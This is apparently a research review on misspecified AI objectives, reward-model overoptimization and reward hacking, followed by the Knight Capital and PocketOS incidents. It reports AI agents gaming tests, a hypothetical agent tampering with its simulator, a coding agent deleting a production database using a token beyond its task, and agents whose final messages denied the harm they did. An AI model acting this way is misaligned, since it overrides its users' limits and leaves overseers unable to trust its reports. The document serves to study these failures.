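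Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the grid agent can choose among a million plans. About half leave the software unchanged, score 0.4 on the objective and are worth 0.5 to the company. All but one of the rest fix bugs, score 0.6 and are worth 0.7. The last plan loosens the safety thresholds, scores 1 and is worth nothing.

| Optimization pressure (λ) | Chance of loosening the thresholds | Average score on the objective | Average value to the company |
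|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under light pressure, the agent mostly picks plans that fix bugs, because there are so many such plans, but under heavy pressure it finds the one plan that exploits the objective.

The paper calls its general result *Goldilocks' Law*. If the designer can supply any number of bits above zero, some combination of objective and pressure beats the contemporary value, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses an objective made of a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so it cancels out on average, while the true reward always favours better policies. The first slight increase in pressure therefore helps.

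The theorem does not specify which level of pressure to choose, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny. A company that saw only the third column of the table would have no reason to stop at 20. Developers already limit optimization by penalizing a language model for moving too far from its original version during reinforcement learning, and by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment, and acknowledge that such limits also reduce what it can achieve.

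### Outcomes that resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that a blackout on Tuesday would be terrible learns nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. In real preferences, the values of similar outcomes are related, so a short instruction such as "avoid blackouts" can rule out an enormous number of futures.

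Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The agent can therefore generalize perfectly within a group but not between groups. The formula stays the same, except that A is now the greatest expected attainability of any group. Since an agent can reach a group by bringing about any of its outcomes, A may be much larger and the requirement much smaller.

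They argue that for the coding agent it would hardly shrink. They assume that the environment has no chance events and that, in any given environment, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the designer still needs a list of millions or billions.

The minimum depends heavily on this assumption. Two outcomes can have the same chance of being attainable but be attainable in different circumstances. Suppose ten million outcomes each have a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the minimum in the earlier example remains 4 million bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can almost always bring about at least one of them, and the minimum drops to about 4 bits.

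Real outcomes probably fall in between. All the futures in which engineers repair a power line by Friday may depend on the delivery of one spare part, so a failed delivery would rule them all out. Futures that differ only in the second at which a log entry appears may share no such obstacle. The paper describes its version of generalization as extreme and leaves other versions for later work. Until someone analyses them, the claim that a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information is plausible for real systems but not proven by the theorems.

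Both theorems also assume that the range of outcomes the agent could bring about reveals nothing about what the designer wants. But the ordinary course of events may reveal a great deal about it. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues point out that people have already changed the world to suit themselves, and that they want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. An agent could learn much about the electricity company's priorities by studying how its engineers run the grid. In the first paper's model, this knowledge does not change what the agent pursues, because the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

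### Correcting the objective later

The designer has to prepare for every box because the objective is fixed in advance. If the designer could wait until the agent had opened its box and then advise it about the contents, about 4 bits would be enough instead of 4 million, because the other 999,999 boxes would no longer matter.

Marklund and colleagues agree that settling everything at the start is "clearly not optimal" and suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works. For example, the electricity company's engineers could reject the first change that loosens a threshold. The agent could ask them whether they care about the number of outages or the number of people without power. It could also notice that the engineers have kept the thresholds strict for years despite the shutdowns.

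This requires people to find out what the agent is doing before it does the damage. The grid agent has tampered with the simulator, the tool the engineers would use to check its work. The agent also has to accept the correction, which a very powerful one might resist. The paper leaves open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

The model also assumes that the agent is optimizing its objective while people use it. Most current systems do not explicitly do this. Developers typically train them with reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy them with fixed parameters. A deployed system acts on the tendencies it learned in training and does not search all possible plans for the one that would have earned the highest reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that some researchers worry these systems may implicitly behave as if they were optimizing an objective.

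This limits the abstract's statement that the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The statement is about objectives, and the models trained on them may not pursue them as single-mindedly as the agent in the theorem does.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a similar gap in the informal argument that misaligned AI would lead to catastrophe. It defines misalignment as giving some kinds of human disempowerment much less negative weight than an agent should. The argument also needs the premise that such an agent would probably pursue some value so far that, if it succeeded, it would permanently disempower humanity. An agent could be misaligned in this sense without pursuing any value that far. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the misaligned agent always does, because it takes the outcome with the highest score,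 however small its lead over the next. Experiments have to establish how closely a trained model resembles that agent, and whether the resemblance grows with capability.

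## Experiments that vary capability while the objective stays wrong

The most direct way to test whether a wrong objective does more damage when the agent is more capable is to keep the objective fixed and vary the agent's capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic attempt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated environments, where the agent drives some of the cars on a highway among simulated human drivers, sets social-distancing rules for a city during the COVID pandemic, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

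For each environment, Pan and colleagues chose a true reward, which stood for what the designers wanted, and flawed versions of it to train agents on. Some gave a consideration too little weight. Others used a different quantity to represent the same idea, or measured the right quantity in too few places. Because the researchers had both rewards, they could see how much true reward each agent lost.

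| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did larger models get less true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes illness too little | No | – |
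| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The experiments mainly used the size of the agent's neural network as a proxy for capability. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the environment. As network size increased, true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards.

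Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in one environment. When they trained Riverraid agents for longer, the true reward first rose along with the flawed one and then fell, although larger networks had caused no such fall in that game. The traffic agent got less true reward when it could choose its acceleration more precisely. The COVID agent got slightly less when more testing gave it a better view of the epidemic. In these last two experiments the flawed reward stayed about the same, so they are weaker evidence for the claim than the results on model size.

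### The car that stops on the ramp

In one traffic task, a larger network finds a damaging strategy that a smaller one misses. A self-driving car waits on a ramp to join a highway full of human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. The small network learns to merge, which slows the cars on the highway a little. The larger network learns to stop on the ramp so that nobody on the highway has to brake. Average speed goes up, but so does average journey time, because the passengers in the stopped car are stuck.

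A made-up example shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 10 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 50 km/h and arrive in 12 minutes. If it stops, the other nine travel at 60 km/h and arrive in 10 minutes, while the tenth is still on the ramp an hour later. While the nine are driving, the average speed is 54 km/h instead of 50. The average journey time is at least 15 minutes instead of 12, and it grows the longer the tenth car waits. The reward does not measure this delay, because a stopped car counts as 0 km/h whether it has waited a minute or a day.

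Pan and colleagues call a sudden change of this kind a *phase transition*, the term physicists use for changes such as water turning to ice. At the threshold, the larger network finds a higher-scoring strategy while the objective stays the same, as with Bostrom's AI that pleases its sponsor. There may also be no gradual route between the two strategies, because a car that merges very slowly would probably hold up everyone and score badly on both rewards.

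Plotting true reward against size for the small networks would therefore have given a researcher little warning about the larger ones, even though no deception was involved. If somebody measures journey times, however, a stopped car is much easier to notice than a superintelligence's plan.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could catch the change without measuring the true reward. The detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already approved. On the merging task, the three detectors they reported scored 53%, 55% and 71%, where guessing scores 50%. Each of the three came close to guessing on at least one task.

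In every environment checked except the merging task, the flawed and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even in the behaviour of the trained agents. A designer who tested whether a reward usually rose and fell with the true one would have approved most of the rewards that later failed.

Two of the five failures count as failures only by a debatable standard. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost true reward because Pan and colleagues included the political damage from imposing rules before people could see many infections. The larger insulin agent reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which the researchers counted as a loss for a patient who cannot afford it. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin,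 the extra insulin would cost more than it saved only if preventing one visit took more than about 4,200 extra units.

### When a second model plays the part of the public

Nobody can write down the true reward for a helpful answer, so this method does not transfer directly to language models. Developers instead ask people which of two answers is better, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and optimize the language model to score highly on it. To measure how far this optimization goes wrong, researchers would have to ask people to judge a huge number of optimized answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people.

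This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to grade the results.

They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to

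R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α measures how fast optimization helps at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors erode that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

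With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would give these gains, in standard deviations of the gold score:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues found their best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n = 60,000. This is evidence that the formula holds beyond the range used to find it, but not evidence about what happens at n = 200 billion.

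As the proxy reward model grew, β shrank smoothly, so optimization could go further before it did harm. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the larger one did not over-optimize more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. It gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. Gao and colleagues had thought the larger model might over-optimize more, and they cautioned that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

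This result is compatible with Pan and colleagues' because the two experiments varied different things. The traffic agents started with no skill, and a larger network could learn strategies that a smaller one did not. Gao and colleagues' two language models could already write a wide range of answers, and the experiment compared them after they had moved equally far from where they started. A larger model need not exploit its reward more under the same optimization pressure, but it may do so if its developers use the extra capability to optimize harder.

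### What later work changed

The reinforcement learning curve also fits results outside the original set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

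The finding that larger reward models are more robust does not always hold. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was designed to exploit the reward model. On average, each model scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on most kinds of attack. However, these models come from different developers and use different data, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only the size.

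Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, which resembles that of Marklund and colleagues, the values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence, they proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

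σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More feedback helps only slowly, because both K and the logarithm must quadruple to double the gain. If 1,000 relevant comparisons supported the first gain, doubling it would take roughly a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A more capable optimizer cannot overcome the limit, because the limit comes from missing information about what people want.

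### Rare errors that are very large

A *KL penalty*, based on the same divergence, is a common way to discourage a language model from moving too far from its original version. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty is meant to limit the damage from an imperfect reward, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for some kinds of error, a model that stays close to its original behaviour can still do much damage.

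As in the earlier model M = G + ξ, the proxy reward U is the sum of true value V and an error X, and the result depends on the error's tail. A tail is *heavy* here if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If X has a heavy tail and V has a light one, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and gaining almost no true value over it.

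The policy does this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. The original model then produces an error above one million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that produces such an error once in every 10,000 answers raises its average reward by about 100 or more. Its divergence from the original model is only about 0.003 nats, because the other 9,999 answers are the same as before. If errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.003 nats could raise the average error by only about 0.08, and raising it by 100 would take 5,000 nats.

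This is why rare, very large errors matter more than the average error. The average error can be zero, and a test on thousands of ordinary answers may never include the answer a strong optimizer would look for. Kwa and colleagues proved that the opposite happens if the errors have light tails and are independent of true value. In that case, true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value has no upper bound.

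In the theorem, "catastrophic" means only that the optimized model ends up no better than the original, which wastes the training but does no harm in itself. Whether the rare answer is harmful depends on what it is. A user can ignore a string of nonsense, but an instruction to a power station could do damage even if the other 9,999 answers were normal.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also used a search method to construct text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, and the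 text was so unlike the chat model's writing that this would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chat model.

The measurements are therefore consistent with light tails and give no sign that these reward models are open to the trick in the theorem, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. The result also leaves Gao and colleagues' curves unexplained, because independent errors with light tails should not make true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value, so the answers a proxy overrates most tend to be bad ones. They also suggest that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails.

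A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this may create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. Financial returns have heavy tails, so an agent with a capped reward has no reason to distinguish a bad day from the loss of the whole fund.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training runs with different kinds of faulty scorer. With one kind, the gap between the score and the true reward widened from the first steps. Random noise made true reward level off. Scorers that were wrong only about the general level of reward did no damage, as we would expect from Sienicki and Sienicki's argument about harmless omissions.

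### Whether larger models hack more

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities". The 2026 experiments show a less consistent relationship, partly because "capabilities" covers both a model's size and how its developers trained it.

The evidence is clearest for capability gained through training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a model that has fallen short of its quarterly quota can reach it by recording an invalid sale. The paper compares four models with versions of the same models given further reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. In every pair, the version with further training exploited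 its task more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without programming and 301% in settings with it.

Letting a model think for longer had a smaller effect. All six models in that comparison exploited their tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Two Claude models exploited their tasks as often with reasoning off as at any other setting.

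In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 completed 77.8% of tasks and used exploits in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which developers made from V3 by reinforcement learning, completed slightly more tasks (81.2%) but used exploits about 23 times as often (13.9%). Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most of the three, 88.5%, and used no exploits. Capability alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in hacking between the two DeepSeek models, which probably reflects what the training rewarded.

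For the same reason, the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from the rates of different companies' models. Models that differ in size usually also differ in training data, instructions and the tools they can use.

Experiments that more directly compare models of several sizes disagree about whether hacking increases with size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a threshold much like the one in the traffic task. Hacking appeared only in models that could recognise how to exploit the scorer when asked, and its rate rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, the rate fell as models grew to 32 billion parameters. It also fell with a better reward, but was still 11.9% in the best combination of size and reward.

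A model's size can also change the effect of a remedy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined a method that trains a model to be consistent with its own outputs. The method reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. It did so in none of the runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where hacking increased on average, though the experiment at that size was small. One suggested explanation is that larger models carry out their exploits more coherently, which makes the behavior more stable.

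These results are easier to reconcile if capability has two opposite effects. A more capable model is better at finding exploits, but it is also better at doing the task properly, so it needs exploits less. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers evidence for the second effect. Some models stopped hacking for a while during training and then started again. When the researchers reduced the number of correct solutions that counted towards learning, the models went back to hacking sooner. Easier problems kept one small model from hacking throughout training, but another, which solved fewer of them, still went back to it.

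If this is right, hacking should be most common on tasks just beyond what a model can do honestly. A larger model would cheat less on today's tasks but might cheat just as much on the harder ones people then give it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this sort in 30 programming projects, from a small data-reading tool to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, but not a second set, which used the features together. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

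Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two sets of tests, but the gaps grew with project size. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the code a project needed. The worst gap was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Project length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

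The measure also mixes cheating with ordinary failure. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. But an agent that builds two working features and fails to make them share data may just lack programming skill. Weaker models would therefore have larger gaps even if they never tried to game a test.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

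The argument about superintelligence assumes that the system consistently pursues the wrong goal. A system that fails in a different way each time may still cause accidents, but it is unlikely to carry out a long plan to acquire resources. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether consistent or inconsistent failures become more common as models improve.

They divided a model's error into two parts:

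error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the part of a model's error that repeats when it tries the same task again, and *variance* is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an AI should set a valve to 50. If it always chooses 60, its bias is 10, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. If it chooses 40 half the time and 60 the other half, its average is correct, so its bias is 0, its variance is 100 and its incoherence is 1. The total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 100 in both cases.

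Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This also held when they compared long and short attempts at the same question.

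As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, models were trained to imitate a program that takes steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

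Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If the valve program's bias (its consistent error) falls from 10 to 2 and its variance from 100 to 36, its total error (bias squared plus variance) falls from 200 to 40, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

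Variance between attempts is also a poor measure of what happens within one attempt. An agent that cheats in half its runs, as GPT-5 did on some ImpossibleBench tasks, would have high variance, but it may cheat competently from beginning to end each time.

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful error in the objective, because the correct answer to a science question is what the questioner wants. This is the most important limit of their study for the question of wrong objectives, and they point it out themselves. They separate bias into a part that comes from the model's failure to follow its training objective and a part that comes from an error in that objective. Greater capability may reduce the first part and the variance towards zero, but it does not correct the objective. They worry that the second part would come to dominate if the objective were badly specified.

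The results from Hägele and colleagues therefore count against the scenario in which a model given a sound objective acquires a different one and pursues it steadily, but not against Wiener's bottle factory, where the objective is wrong from the start. The researchers likewise conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important.

Averaging many attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with one of the OpenAI models. This works for exam questions because only the final answer counts. It doesn't work for an agent that has already deleted a file, because averaging that attempt with others won't restore the file.

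### Lost reward and harm

All of these experiments measure scores rather than harm in the world. No real passengers were stuck on the ramp in the traffic task. The "true" reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the output of another model, and they acknowledge that it leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they actually want. A drop of half a standard deviation in the gold score could mean that the answers had become long-winded or that they had become dangerous.

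The experiments also vary how well an agent searches but barely change what it has access to. In the traffic task, the large network controlled the same accelerator as the small one, and the worst it could do was leave a car standing still. The claim that harm grows with power is about access as well as capability. To test the effect of access, researchers would have to keep the same model and the same flawed objective, give the model access to more and more of a system, and measure the damage in money, time or injuries. They would also have to let people try to intervene, since the simulated drivers in the traffic task had no way to complain.

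The older results also don't cover an agent that deliberately manipulates its scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might break down once models could. The reasoning models of 2026 can read a scoring program and write code to defeat it. In a benchmark this only produces a false pass, but the same code could do serious damage in a hospital or a bank.

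## Small mistakes with wide access: Knight Capital in 2012 and PocketOS in 2026

The experiments varied how well an agent searches and left its access almost unchanged. A 2012 accident on the US stock market was nearly the reverse case, because the program involved did not search for anything but could send orders straight to the market. A mistake in installing the program cost its owner more than $460 million.

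Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent it to trading venues as one or more "child" orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the 2012 accident, and its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the best record of what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

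### The eighth server

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had switched on the old Power Peg function. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would switch on the new code instead. Its technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and one of them failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

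On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router.

The defective code processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per order, and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its trading also moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price shifted by over 10%.

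Knight's staff had some warning. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from. Technicians then tried an ordinary remedy for a bad update by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this caused the flag to switch on Power Peg on those servers too.

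Copying a file to only seven of eight servers is a small mistake. It is arguably a malfunction rather than an error in an objective, though the eighth server followed its instructions exactly, and those instructions differed from what Knight wanted. The router repeated a step it had always been able to perform, and did not search for ways to trade more, as an optimizer would. The loss became so large because the router could repeat that step 1,500 times a second with the firm's money.

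### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The second accident involved a much more capable system. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

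Most of what is publicly known comes from the company's founder, Crane, who posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X the next day. According to the post, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not work together. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

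To do so, it needed a token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that he had no idea it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The production data disappeared in nine seconds, along with the backups, which according to Crane were in the same volume. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old.

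The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, quoted both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full". These reports all rest on statements by the two companies, but the companies agree, and by then Crane had no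 obvious reason to flatter Railway. Little or no data therefore seems to have been permanently lost, and the main harm was a few days of disruption. Some later accounts miss this, such as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which was published in August and still describes the backups as unrecoverable.

PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier, in a thread on Railway's support forum titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently. A later customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS rescue when asking for help with a different kind of deletion in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply on the forum was that Railway could do nothing if customers had no backups of their own.

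### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the rules it had broken.

This reply is the main evidence that the agent mistook the production data for test data, but it is weak evidence. A language model asked to explain an action writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far, which here contained a disaster, a set of rules and an angry question. The explanation may be right, but the agent could have written much the same thing if it had never considered where the data belonged.

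In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran current models through them, but did not count the agents' explanations as evidence. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. News reports can be wrong too. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The PocketOS story has better support, because Railway confirmed the command and the token's excessive permissions. However, only Crane has described the agent's task, instructions and reasons.

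The rule that the agent confessed to breaking forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the action that did the damage. Anyone who understood the rule's purpose would still have applied it to the volume.

### Narrower permissions

If the token had only been able to manage domains, Railway would have rejected the command. The credential mismatch would have remained, and someone might have spent a few minutes dealing with it.

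Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had such a token. He wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. He admitted that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. But if the domains belonged to the live site, the natural choice would have been a token for the production environment, which might still have been able to delete production storage. The safest token would also have limited the kinds of action it allowed.

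Knight's router needed permission to trade, so the useful limit was on how much it could trade. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The table shows estimates of what the same missed server would have cost under different limits. The estimates scale positions and losses in proportion to the number of trades, which probably overstates the smaller losses, because Knight's own trading moved prices.

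| Limit on the router | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that worked (what happened) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Staff disconnect it after 5 minutes | 440,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| It stops by itself at $2 million | 1,200 | $2 million | $140,000 |
| It makes one trade every ten seconds for 45 minutes | 270 | $450,000 | $31,000 |

At the average rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted in that time, so only an automatic stop could have held the loss to that level.

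### Confirmation

Nobody can individually approve 1,500 trades a second, so a confirmation step at Knight would have had to come earlier, when the technician installed the code. According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the accident. The check would have required a second technician's time.

At PocketOS, a request for confirmation would have come at the right moment, just before the deletion, but whether it worked would have depended on its wording. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and a busy person who believed the agent was working on test data might well have approved the deletion of "3d2c42fb". The same person would have been much less likely to approve it if told that the volume held the company's live database.

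Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this, although they tested warnings to the agent, not to its user. On incidents that the models usually repeated, adding a note after each tool output that stated the danger and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note that gave the fact but not the consequence left harm at 58%. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's message also did little, with harm at 67% to 80% across the models. This fits what happened to the rules at PocketOS.

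They also tested confirmation by requiring a simulated user to approve actions. None of the five models did any harm in 27 sessions each, but this user was idealised and approved only what the task had asked for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna also finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation, 7 of 27 (26%) compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

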